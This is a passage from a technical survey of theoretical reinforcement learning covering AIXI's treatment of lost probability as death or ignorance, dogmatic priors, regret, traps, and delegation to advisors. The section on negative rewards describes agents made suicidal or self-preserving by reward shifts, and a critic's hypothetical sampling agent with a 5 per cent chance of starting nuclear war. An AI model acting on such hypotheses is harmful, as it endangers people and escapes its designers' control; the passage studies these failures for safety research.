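The two calculations agree because, for semimeasures of this kind and any bounded, measurable utility function, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the credal set. This follows from results that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1995. An agent that maximises the integral therefore chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

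The third option is to renormalise, dividing the probabilities of the observations at each step by their sum so that they add up to 1. In the perilous environment, the reward of 2 then becomes certain, and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2.

### When the usual value function comes back

AIXI's usual value function multiplies each reward by its weight and by the probability that the interaction lasts long enough for the agent to receive it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this equals the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum if there are finitely many possible rewards, none of them is negative, and 0 is one of them. Under these conditions, the worst continuation of any finite history is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death because neither adds anything to what the agent has already collected.

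The perilous environment fails the condition because 0 is not a possible reward. Suppose we add 0 to the list of possible rewards but leave the environment unchanged, so it still never gives 0. The worst continuation is now 0 forever, and the worst-case value of action 2 drops from 4/3 to 2/3. A reward the agent never receives can therefore reverse its preference. This is odd, but the worst-case reading at least treats the change consistently, since an agent that is truly ignorant of what follows has no grounds for ruling that reward out.

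For utility functions that are never negative, the worst-case reading is also a special case of assigning utilities to finite histories. If each finite history gets the lowest utility that any of its continuations could have, the ordinary expected utility under P equals the Choquet integral, so an agent maximising either one behaves the same way. The converse fails because a finite history can be given a higher utility than its worst continuation, and the resulting expected utility may not equal the Choquet integral of any utility function on infinite histories.

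Hutter's original definition of the value function for an infinite horizon counted rewards only in histories that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives a case where this goes wrong. One action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a reward of 0.01, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the first action has value 0, because no history that starts with it is infinite, so the agent takes the second. The usual value function includes rewards received before the environment ends, so the agent takes the first.

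### Death and negative rewards

Martin and colleagues defend the death reading. A policy chooses actions in response to observations, so if no observation arrives, the agent can do nothing more, and they find it natural to call this death. They prove that any policy's value is the same whether the interaction ends or the agent enters a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. An agent that maximises reward therefore treats death as worth 0, although nobody specified that value in its goals.

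Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that brings certain death, provided that some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1, can therefore make a self-preserving agent suicidal. With an ordinary probability distribution, adding the same constant to every reward would not change the agent's behaviour.

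Subtracting 3 from each reward in the perilous environment shows how this works. Action 1 now pays −2 and action 2 pays −1.

| Treatment of lost probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Always action 1, rewards lowered by 3 | Always action 2, rewards lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 from then on | 1 | ⅔ | −2 | −⅓ |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Renormalised | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

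Lowering the rewards changes the ranking only under the death reading, because the value of death stays at 0 while the worst case moves down with the other rewards. Keeping the ranking would require lowering the reward of the death state too, which means writing that state into the environment explicitly.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device. An agent that wants to die would shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk, and that it would be hard to design a safe way for it to end its existence.

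They also show that survival misleads a Bayesian agent. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the perilous environment and to a safe twin in which action 2 always pays 2. Each time it takes action 2 and survives, the odds in favour of the safe twin double. After ten survivals they are 1,024 to 1, and the agent puts the chance of dying at the next step at about 0.0005, when the true chance may be ½. Only its own death could correct this belief, and it learns nothing from dying. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk tends to zero along the history it experiences, even in a dangerous computable environment. AIXI can still believe that other actions would kill it. If one action is safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it never collects the evidence that would make it think jumping is safe.

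### Which treatment to choose

The death reading needs a link between where programs stop and what would destroy the agent, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for one. A program may stop after some simple pattern of observations that has nothing to do with danger. A program that correctly models the agent's destruction may also keep printing blank observations forever, as a broken camera would. *Bad Universal Priors* calls the use of semimeasures primarily a technical trick, and its results do not depend on any interpretation of them.

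Reading the loss as ignorance avoids this problem, but it does not explain why the agent should assume the worst. One could argue that an agent cannot steer events it cannot predict, so it should expect them to go worse than events it controls. That supports some pessimism, but hardly assuming the worst continuation in every case. Wyeth and Hutter grant that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. The worst-case rule does make values easier to approximate than they are for some utility functions under the death reading. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the work with Hutter, Wyeth calls this one line of evidence that pessimism in the face of ignorance may be natural, and adds that the implications need further study.

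Renormalising clearly helps with one kind of sequence, in which every even bit copies the bit before it and the odd bits follow no computable rule. The even bits are easy to predict, but no program generates the whole sequence, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not apply. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, prove that the normalised predictor's probability for the correct even bit tends to 1, and that for some sequences of this kind the unnormalised predictor's does not. They had not expected normalisation to matter, because other results in the field do not depend on it. The result fits the ignorance reading well, because if the missing probability is only unassigned, it makes sense to give it to the programs that still make predictions.

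There are many ways to renormalise, and the choice between them can change what an agent does. Suppose two hypotheses each have a weight of ½. One gives heaven a probability of 1, and the other gives hell a probability of ½ and otherwise stops predicting. Their mixture gives heaven ½ and hell ¼, so normalising the mixture makes the probability of heaven ⅔. Normalising each hypothesis before mixing makes it ½. An agent offered a bet that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if heaven appears would accept under the first method and refuse under the second. Lattimore and colleagues consider Solomonoff's method, which normalises the mixture, the most attractive philosophically and technically. Wyeth and Hutter do not think any method is canonical, but suggest looking for one with a philosophical justification.

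The choice between the termination and ignorance readings is still open. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies agents that plan with a learned approximation to a Bayesian mixture, and assumes that all predictions add up to 1. Suwandi notes that extending the results to semimeasures would require choosing between the two readings. For anyone specifying an agent, ignorance seems the safer default, because it does not implicitly assign a value of 0 to an event that the designer never mentioned. It is less clear whether to combine it with the worst case or with renormalisation.

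### The choice of universal machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. An environment that takes 50 bits to describe in one language may take 500 in another. The difference is bounded, because a program for one universal machine also runs on another with an interpreter in front of it. So for any two universal machines, there is a constant c, the same for every environment, such that the two complexities differ by at most c bits.

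For prediction, the total error is bounded by a multiple of the complexity, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds the same pattern for learned approximations, where changing the machine keeps the form of the average-case guarantee but can change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of up to 4^c. For a 100-bit interpreter (c = 100), that factor is about 10⁶⁰. The constant does not grow with time, but it may be too large to ignore in practice.

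AIXI has no such protection against a bad prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and a bad prior can stop it from taking the actions that would show the prior to be wrong. A predictor's mistakes get corrected because it sees the next observation whatever it predicted.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter's main construction starts from a fact about universal mixtures, which give positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class. Mixing any universal mixture ξ with any single environment from the class, in rational proportions, produces another universal mixture. A universal mixture can therefore give a chosen environment weight arbitrarily close to 1.

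For a computable policy π and a small number ε, let ν be the environment that behaves like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior is the mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. After any such history, ν has posterior weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε).

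Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between two slot machines, A and B. In fact, A gives an average reward of 0.2 and B gives 0.9. Let π be "always play A", and let ε = 0.01. The agent believes with probability 0.99 that playing B even once leads to hell forever.

- Following π is worth about 0.2, because ν and ξ agree on what A pays.
- Playing B is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099.

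The agent plays A forever. It would try B only if its expected reward from A fell to around 0.01. More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that if a history is consistent with π, and following π from there has an expected value above ε under ξ, then the action π prescribes is the only optimal one. It follows that for every computable policy and any chosen margin, some universal prior makes AIXI perform within that margin of the policy in every environment. If the agent cares about only a fixed number of steps, this also holds for uncomputable policies.

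The same trick can make AIXI bad at predicting. Under a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI follows a policy that gets only every third bit of a sequence right, which earns an average reward of ⅓, less than random guessing would. But the threat of hell works only on an agent that looks ahead. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it succeeds at sequence prediction under any universal prior.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture. It pairs every environment with a second one that behaves identically while the agent follows π but punishes any deviation, and the prior gives the second much more weight. The argument should also work for utility functions that are not based on rewards, as long as the environment can produce observations that are bad for the agent whatever it does next.

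A second construction, the indifference prior, makes all policies equally good. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent cares about m steps. The construction uses a machine that reads the first m bits of each program and flips the action at step t if bit t is 1. If the program's bits are chosen by coin tosses, the environment receives a random action at each step, whatever the agent chose. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine is artificial, since all of its programs are longer than m bits, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases but the machine stays the same.

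### What remains of AIXI's optimality

*From AGI to ASI* describes how AIXI supports Shane Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. AIXI maximises expected reward under its own prior, so by definition it gets the highest possible score, but only if the measure and the agent use the same universal machine. Leike and Hutter show that if the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest that any policy gets.

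One can also leave AIXI unchanged and change the prior used to measure intelligence. If AIXI's first action is a, the new prior can give weight 1 − ε to an environment where a leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most ε, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. Under another universal prior, doing nothing is close to the most intelligent policy.

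Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds for any prior, but only because every policy is Pareto optimal. If a policy π′ improved on a policy π in this way, the two would choose different actions at some history that both can reach. We can construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than π′ in this environment, so π′ does not do at least as well in every environment. The new environment is always computable, even if π is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action.

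Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although it may still serve as a gold standard. The theorems show that bad universal priors exist, but not that a prior based on an ordinary programming language would be one. Most people would call the dogmatic machine unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Requiring short interpreters in both directions between the new machine and a trusted one does not help much. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the trusted machine's programs. In the other direction, the interpreter is short if π and ε are simple. The requirement also leaves open which machine to trust.

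In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a trusted machine by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but he proved that the stable set of weights he was looking for does not exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging over all universal machines gives the same class of priors as using a single machine, so choosing weights for the machines amounts to choosing one machine.

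## Learning the true environment, regret and irreversible mistakes

Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI plays slot machine A forever and earns 0.2 per step, even though machine B would yield 0.9. AIXI is still Bayes-optimal. Bayes-optimality concerns average performance over all the environments in the prior, so it guarantees nothing about performance in any particular environment, including the true one. Anyone who wants to rely on such an agent needs a stronger guarantee, namely that in every environment in the class, the agent will do nearly as well as if it had known from the start which environment it was in.

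### Regret and Bayesian regret

Let V(π, μ, γ) be the expected utility of policy π in environment μ when the discount factor is γ. The regret of π in μ is

Reg(π, μ, γ) = [the highest V(π′, μ, γ) of any policy π′] − V(π, μ, γ).

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, so does regret. AIXI's regret at the slot machines is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Regret is measured against the best policy for μ, so a disaster that no policy could have prevented adds nothing to it.

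Bayesian regret is the average of these regrets, weighted by the prior:

BReg(π, γ) = the sum of w(ν) · Reg(π, ν, γ) over all environments ν.

The highest achievable utilities in this sum do not depend on π, so the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret also has the highest expected utility. In the heaven-and-hell example, with weights of 0.4 for L and 0.6 for R, going right first has regret 1 in L and 0 in R, so its Bayesian regret is 0.4. Going left first has a Bayesian regret of 0.6.

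The size of the Bayesian regret, unlike the ranking of policies, depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If we merge L and R into one environment that tosses a biased coin to decide where heaven is, the agent can't know the result in advance, so the best achievable utility is 0.6 and going right has regret 0. Regret compares the agent's utility with the best it could achieve if it knew the true environment but not the outcomes of chance events in it, so someone has to decide which uncertainty to treat as the agent's ignorance and which as chance.

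### Why one utility function is not enough

An agent can lose utility while it learns which environment it is in. Suppose mistakes in the heaven-and-hell example can be undone. In environment L′, going left brings heaven for that step only, and going right brings hell for that step only. Environment R′ is the reverse. An agent can go left once, see what happens, and choose correctly from then on. Its regret is 0 in L′ and 1 − γ in R′, because the first step carries a fraction 1 − γ of the total weight.

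No policy avoids this loss in both environments. If the agent goes left first with probability p, its regret is at least (1 − p)(1 − γ) in L′ and at least p(1 − γ) in R′. With γ = 0.9, every policy therefore has a regret of at least 0.05 in one of the two. A longer life does not help, because the first step always has a tenth of the weight in the utility function. Other fixed continuous utility functions have the same limitation, because a finite number of steps determines their value to within any ε, and an agent can learn only a limited amount in that time.

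A theory of learning therefore needs a family of utility functions that give the agent more and more time to learn. The usual choice is the discounted sum of rewards for every γ below 1. A class of environments is learnable if there are policies π_γ, one for each γ, such that Reg(π_γ, μ, γ) tends to 0 as γ tends to 1 for every μ in the class. The class containing L′ and R′ is learnable, since 1 − γ tends to 0.

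The policy may depend on γ, so the agent can explore for longer when its horizon is longer, but the policy cannot depend on μ. Regret may shrink much more slowly in some environments than in others. A class that contains only one environment is always learnable, because the agent can follow the best policy for that environment. Kosoy made this point when a critic of the learning-theoretic agenda objected that learnability would rule out any world that obeys the second law of thermodynamics. If everything eventually runs down whatever the agent does, running down adds no regret.

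One could instead fix γ and require only that the agent's choices eventually become optimal, but this is much weaker. With γ = 0.9, an agent could meet this requirement by acting at random for 1,000 steps and optimally afterwards, when less than 10⁻⁴⁵ of the total weight remains. Kosoy prefers the limit in γ for this reason.

### Bayes-optimal policies learn whatever is learnable

If a countable class of environments is learnable and the prior gives every environment in it a positive weight, then the Bayes-optimal policies, one for each γ, learn the class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short proof.

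1. Since the class is learnable, there is some family of policies π_γ whose regret tends to 0 in every environment.
2. The Bayesian regret of π_γ then tends to 0 as well. For any δ > 0, finitely many environments carry all but δ of the prior weight. The remaining ones contribute at most δ, because no regret exceeds 1, and the regrets in the finitely many all shrink to 0.
3. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret of any policy, so its Bayesian regret also tends to 0.
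4. No term in the sum exceeds the total, so w(μ) · Reg(μ) ≤ BReg for each environment μ. Dividing by w(μ) gives a regret of at most BReg / w(μ), which tends to 0 because w(μ) is a fixed positive number.

With equal weights on L′ and R′, trying left first is Bayes-optimal and has a Bayesian regret of (1 − γ)/2. The bound in step 4 is then 1 − γ, which equals the regret in R′.

Both assumptions about the prior matter. The argument in the *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* uses the fact that a regret of ε in μ contributes w(μ) · ε to Bayesian regret. If μ has weight 0, its contribution is 0 even if the agent does arbitrarily badly there. In an uncountable class, only countably many environments can have positive weight. The theorem also applies only if the true environment belongs to the class.

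The theorem explains what made the dogmatic prior so harmful. Change the slot-machine example so that the agent still assigns probability 0.99 to something bad about machine B, but the bad thing is only that B always pays 0. With probability 0.01, B always pays 0.9. Trying B once costs 0.2 × (1 − γ) if B is bad and gains 0.7 if it is good. The agent tries B if

0.01 × 0.7 > 0.99 × 0.2 × (1 − γ),

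which holds when γ is above about 0.965. A patient agent overcomes its pessimism because the test is cheap. Under the dogmatic prior the same 0.99 went to a hypothesis in which trying B once leads to hell forever, and no amount of patience makes that test cheap.

So for a learnable class, the choice of weights affects how fast the agent learns but not whether it does. The effect on speed can be very large. Under a Solomonoff prior, an environment that takes 50 bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the bound in step 4 guarantees a regret below 0.01 in that environment only once Bayesian regret is below about 10⁻¹⁷.

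A countable class of environments is learnable if every finite subset of it is learnable. The agent can work with the first N environments on a list and let N grow slowly enough, as γ tends to 1, that its regret in all N keeps shrinking. Countable classes of bandits, for example, are learnable. A bandit is an environment like a row of slot machines, where the probability of each observation depends only on the latest action. The agent can play the machine with the best average reward so far and try the others less and less often.

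### Traps

The original environments L and R are not learnable together. If the agent goes right first with probability p, its regret is p in L and 1 − p in R, for every γ. A deterministic policy therefore has a regret of 1 in one of them, and tossing a fair coin gives a regret of ½ in both. AIXI's class of environments contains L and R, so that class is not learnable either, and the theorem about Bayes-optimal policies does not apply to it.

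More generally, a trap is an action that loses value in the long run. For an environment with finitely many states, let V⁰(s) be the limit, as γ tends to 1, of the best utility achievable from state s, and let Q⁰(s, a) be the same limit when the agent must first take action a. Action a is a trap if Q⁰(s, a) is lower than V⁰(s). Every state has at least one action that is not a trap, because V⁰(s) equals the highest Q⁰(s, a) among the available actions. For a fixed γ, the boundary between traps and other actions is vague, and Kosoy suggests counting any action that loses a substantial fraction of the value as a trap.

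Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most known regret bounds avoid this problem instead of solving it. Some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either the environment resets after each one or regret compares the agent with the best policy for the current episode, taking earlier episodes as given. Under this comparison, if an agent wrecks its only spacecraft in episode 3, the loss adds nothing to its regret from episode 4 on.

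Algorithms that satisfy such bounds for broad classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. Suppose an agent next to a cliff has a 0.001 probability of randomly stepping over the edge at each time step. The probability that it has fallen after 5,000 time steps is 0.993. This is harmless in a simulator, but Kosoy considers it unacceptable for surgery, rescue work or expensive machinery that no simulation reproduces faithfully.

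### The password game

Ruling out traps does not make learning fast. Kosoy shows this with a game in which the agent types bits into a terminal. After 20 bits, the terminal checks them against a fixed password. A wrong password returns the agent to an empty screen, while the right one takes it to a state with reward 1, where it can stay as long as it likes. All other states have reward 0.

Nothing in this environment is irreversible. An agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in fewer than 40 steps, so the environment has a small diameter, which is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Its description is also short, consisting of the rules and the 20-bit password. But there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible passwords, and a wrong guess rules out only that password. On average the agent needs about 524,000 attempts, or 10.5 million steps,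 to find the right one.

The class of all 20-bit password games is learnable, because the agent can try every password and the resulting loss becomes negligible as γ tends to 1. The table compares this class with the two earlier examples. For the levers and for heaven and hell, it gives the regret of an agent that goes left first in the environment where left is wrong. For the password, it gives the regret of an agent that tries passwords one by one, averaged over all passwords.

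| Discount factor | Reversible levers (L′ and R′) | Heaven and hell (L and R) | 20-bit password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.999999999 | 0.000000001 | 1 | 0.01 |

One might have hoped for a regret bound polynomial in description length K and diameter D, which would limit the total reward lost over T steps to something like K × D × √T. Description length measures how much information the agent has to learn, and regret in bandit problems grows only with the square root of that amount.

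With a 100-bit password and 2⁵⁰ steps, the bound allows an average loss per step of 100 × 200 / 2²⁵, or about 0.0006, leaving out constants. But the agent can test only about 10¹³ of the 10³⁰ passwords, so it almost certainly earns nothing and loses nearly 1 per step. A bound with other exponents also fails if it requires total regret to grow more slowly than T, because any polynomial in the password's length grows more slowly than the number of passwords, which doubles with every bit.

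As a remedy, Kosoy proposes separating structured from random information. An agent could hope to infer the rules of the game from patterns in what it observes, because they are structured, but the password is random, and no method beats trying every possibility. Algorithmic statistics, the study of structure in individual strings, measures this difference with a quantity called sophistication. It describes a string x using a program p, which contains the structure, and an input y, which contains the randomness. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that outputs x on some input y, where p and y together are at most c bits longer than the shortest description of x.

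A regret bound could be polynomial in the structured part, P, and exponential only in the rest, K − P. If the rules take 300 bits and the password takes 20, the exponential factor is around 2²⁰, which the game requires. A bound exponential in the whole description would have a factor of 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶. Kosoy offers the first kind of bound as something to hope for, not as a theorem. The right value of the slack c is uncertain, though one suggestion is the logarithm of K.

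A related option is to treat the password as randomness within the environment. All the password games then merge into one environment with a random password, and the agent that tries every possible password has no regret. This seems fair, since no learner could have done better, but the agent still earns nothing for millions of steps.

### Assuming that mistakes can be undone

The simplest response to traps is to exclude them. A finite-state communicating environment has finitely many states, which the agent may observe only partly. From any state, the agent has some policy that reaches any other state with probability 1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states that any class of such environments is learnable.

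The assumption fails in the real world, where people die and glass breaks. It also fails when the environment contains other agents with memories, because the agent cannot make them forget an insult or a broken promise. Kosoy has looked for a weaker assumption. Physics is irreversible, but a world with a steady source of usable energy, such as the sun, may be reversible for practical purposes if the agent does nothing too drastic. Alternatively, reality may come in layers, each safe to explore for an agent that has already studied the earlier ones. Evolution, human societies and individual people could be successive learners of this kind, each starting from what the previous one learned.

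The critic of the 2018 agenda doubted that our world is like this, noting that most species that ever existed are extinct. People restricted ozone-damaging chemicals because they had scientific knowledge and policies that no individual could have discovered alone, and avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought rather than trial and error. Kosoy replied that learning, broadly understood, includes building models and passing on knowledge, so an agent need not start a nuclear war to learn that it is a bad idea. The harder problem, which Kosoy acknowledges, is stating the assumption about layers without assuming that the prior is learnable.

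### Asking for help

An advisor who knows the dangers can teach the agent what it could not safely learn on its own. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent at each step either acts itself or delegates to an advisor and observes the advisor's action and its result. Kosoy requires that the advisor never take an action that is a trap, and that in every state it have a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

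This does not require a good advisor. A row of slot machines has no traps, so even an advisor who picks machines at random qualifies. An agent that always delegated to that advisor would earn only an average reward, so the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

Kosoy's algorithm builds on posterior sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor. Before taking an action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability becomes very small, since a single one could otherwise make it delegate forever.

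In the heaven and hell example, an advisor goes left in L and right in R. The agent cannot tell that either action is safe, so it delegates the first step to the advisor. If the advisor goes left, the agent concludes that it is in L and ends up in heaven with no regret. This single delegation makes the pair of environments learnable, which it is not without the advisor.

For finitely many hypotheses, each with finitely many states and actions, Kosoy proves that regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and that the number of delegations grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). Ignoring the constants, an agent with γ = 0.9999 has a regret of about 0.1 and delegates about 10 times. With γ = 0.99999999, it has a regret of about 0.01 and delegates about 100 times over a horizon of about a hundred million steps. The fraction of steps on which the agent delegates therefore approaches zero as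 γ approaches 1. However, the constants are large. The one for regret grows at least as fast as N^(3/2) for N hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses it is 1,000 or more, and the bound is of little use unless γ is extremely close to 1. One also has to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular γ.

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, proved an earlier version with the same exponent and also proved learnability for countably many hypotheses. That version also allows for corrupt states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable any longer, provided the advisor never leads the agent into one and some near-optimal action also avoids them. In a still earlier setting, only the advisor could see the reward, and the optimal action had to be the one the advisor was most likely to choose.

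Kosoy acknowledges that no human advisor avoids every trap, and that it makes little sense to assume an advisor who can already prevent every catastrophe if the purpose of the AI is to prevent them.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead measure success by the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs while asking a mentor only a limited number of questions. The researchers prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor could behave in any way, answers about past situations give no information about the next one. But there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both tend to 0 as the number of rounds grows,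 provided the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense when mistakes aren't catastrophic.

This criterion is much stricter than the usual one for regret. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a 0.001 risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds. The agent's average regret per round is tiny, but its chance of surviving every round is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total regret, not just the average, to tend to 0 as the number of rounds grows. The paper turns the problem of avoiding catastrophe into a standard active learning problem, in which a learner chooses which cases to ask about.

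These results concern particular classes of environments or mentors, whereas *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to an agent with a universal prior. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty indicates that optimising is risky. Its total regret relative to the best of its mentors grows more slowly than time. Its own optimising policy does not trigger any given event with a short description before a mentor has triggered it. The class of all computable environments is not learnable, so a guarantee this broad has to use a weaker benchmark than the optimal policy. If every mentor misses a great opportunity, the agent may miss it too and have no regret by this measure. The agent is also uncomputable, and the guarantee does not rule out that it builds an unsafe successor.

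### Widening the set of safe actions

An agent without an advisor may still know that some actions are safe. It can start with only the actions that are safe under every hypothesis it takes seriously, then add others as its observations rule out the hypotheses under which they are unsafe. Kosoy calls this approach the expanding safety envelope.

Suppose a machine has ten power settings and breaks permanently above some unknown level. The agent knows that settings 1 to 3 are safe and that a warning light comes on at the highest safe setting. It can go up one setting at a time until the light comes on, and so find the best setting without breaking the machine. Without a warning light, setting 4 might break the machine, so the agent can't safely add to the settings it knows are safe.

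The guarantee therefore requires that the agent can discover the safe actions it needs one after another, using only actions already known to be safe. The heaven and hell example doesn't meet this requirement, because neither first action is safe under both hypotheses. A rich prior causes a similar problem, since almost any action is disastrous under some hypothesis it contains. Kosoy expects that with such priors the agent can discover safe actions only approximately, and that guaranteeing optimal behaviour for an agent that sometimes takes risks is probably intractable. A more modest aim is a lower bound on performance once the agent's beliefs come close to a prior under which it can discover safe actions step by step.

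*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that an algorithm called SOOPER satisfies a safety constraint throughout learning, while its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. However, learning over a series of episodes is easier than learning in a single life.

### Giving up regret

The critic of the 2018 agenda urged a more radical response: stop asking for vanishing regret and maximise expected utility under a fixed prior, as AIXI does. Kosoy had described an agent that has a minute to press one of two buttons, one leading to heaven and the other to hell. The critic answered that the theory should exclude neither of the two possible environments. The critic also argued that asymptotic optimality suits limited optimisation problems but not decisions that steer a civilisation, and that an algorithm that achieves it would be unlikely to avoid very bad outcomes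 in our world.

In one of the critic's examples, an agent that uses posterior sampling assigns a 5 per cent probability to a hypothesis under which nuclear war is good, say because it would delay other destructive technologies. Because the agent acts on a randomly chosen hypothesis, it would have a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war in every learning period. An expected-utility maximiser would weigh that hypothesis against the others and refrain. Kosoy suggested that the sampling agent would discard the hypothesis before acting on it, but said only that it might be possible to formalise this idea.

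Kosoy accepted that one could drop regret bounds and aim only to approach Bayes-optimality, but thought this would be a mistake. Even that goal seems computationally feasible only for certain learnable classes. Kosoy also wanted a theory of intelligence to explain why intelligent agents do well in the actual world, not only on average over a prior. Bayesian agents with simple priors often do badly because of what Kosoy called Bayesian paranoia, the same untested fear of hell that the dogmatic prior produces. Some optimism has a better record. Early experimenters with electricity and chemistry, for example, went ahead without knowing enough physics to be sure that they would not destroy the world.

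The critic replied that living things have good priors because evolution tries many and keeps those that work. But the critic also granted that we need an explanation for why there is a simple prior that does well in our universe, and that Bayesianism does not provide one.

An agent facing the two buttons has to press one, and expected utility gives it a way to choose where regret gives none. The critic is right that no regret guarantee can cover an unaided agent there. But expected utility alone cannot distinguish a sensible prior from a dogmatic one, since the Bayes-optimal agent for each prior maximises expected utility under that prior. Someone who gives up regret therefore needs another way to judge the prior.

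### Which utility functions an agent can learn to satisfy

All of these results use discounted rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, ask which other utility functions on infinite histories allow learning. Their environments have finitely many states, which the learner can observe. The learner first collects data, and may return to the starting state at any time. It then outputs a policy. Its performance while collecting data does not count, so traps do not matter and it can have a single fixed utility function.

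A utility function is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for any ε and δ, some algorithm outputs a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The data it needs must stay within a limit that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. The limit cannot depend on the environment's transition probabilities, since the learner does not know them.

Yang and his co-authors prove that every continuous utility function is PAC-learnable. For any margin of error, there is an n such that the first n steps of a history determine its utility to within that margin. (They require the same n to work for all histories, which follows from continuity when there are finitely many states and actions.) The learner can therefore treat the task as an n-step problem with a single reward at the end, and algorithms for such problems already exist. If the utility function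 is also computable, there is a limit on the computation needed as well as on the number of samples. The results cover reward machines, for example, which are small automata that give discounted rewards based on the history so far, such as whether the agent touched fire before it reached a goal.

Some discontinuous utility functions are not learnable. In 2022 the same three researchers proved this for objectives in linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually p" and "always p" over an infinite future. For example, suppose the goal is never to observe hell, and the agent has two actions, one safe and one that brings hell with probability q each time the agent takes it. Taking the safe action forever has utility 1, while taking the risky one forever has utility 0, because the agent will observe hell with probability 1. The learner needs around 1/q trials to find out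 which action is risky. If q is one in a million, a thousand trials will almost certainly not reveal it. No fixed number of trials is enough for every q, because q can always be smaller.

With discounting, a very small q hardly matters, so the learner can safely ignore a difference in q that is too small to detect. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step until it observes hell, and γ is 0.9, then a risk of one in a million per step lowers its utility by about 0.00001.

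The goal of never observing hell is upper semicontinuous, so a best policy exists in every environment, but no limited amount of data is enough to find a good one. Yang and colleagues also show that continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Their theorem does not help an agent that cannot start again. For example, a discounted sum of rewards is continuous, and in L and R a learner that can reset needs only one trial to find heaven, but an agent with a single life may spend all of it in hell.

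## When the true environment is not in the prior

The theorem that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable class assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This assumption almost never holds for an agent in the real world. Learning theorists call a problem realizable if it holds and nonrealizable if it doesn't.

### Why the truth falls outside

An agent can only use hypotheses that it has the resources to compute. The world contains the agent's own hardware and much more, so an exact model of the world would need more computation than the agent has. Gelb (2025) calls this problem irreflexivity in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*.

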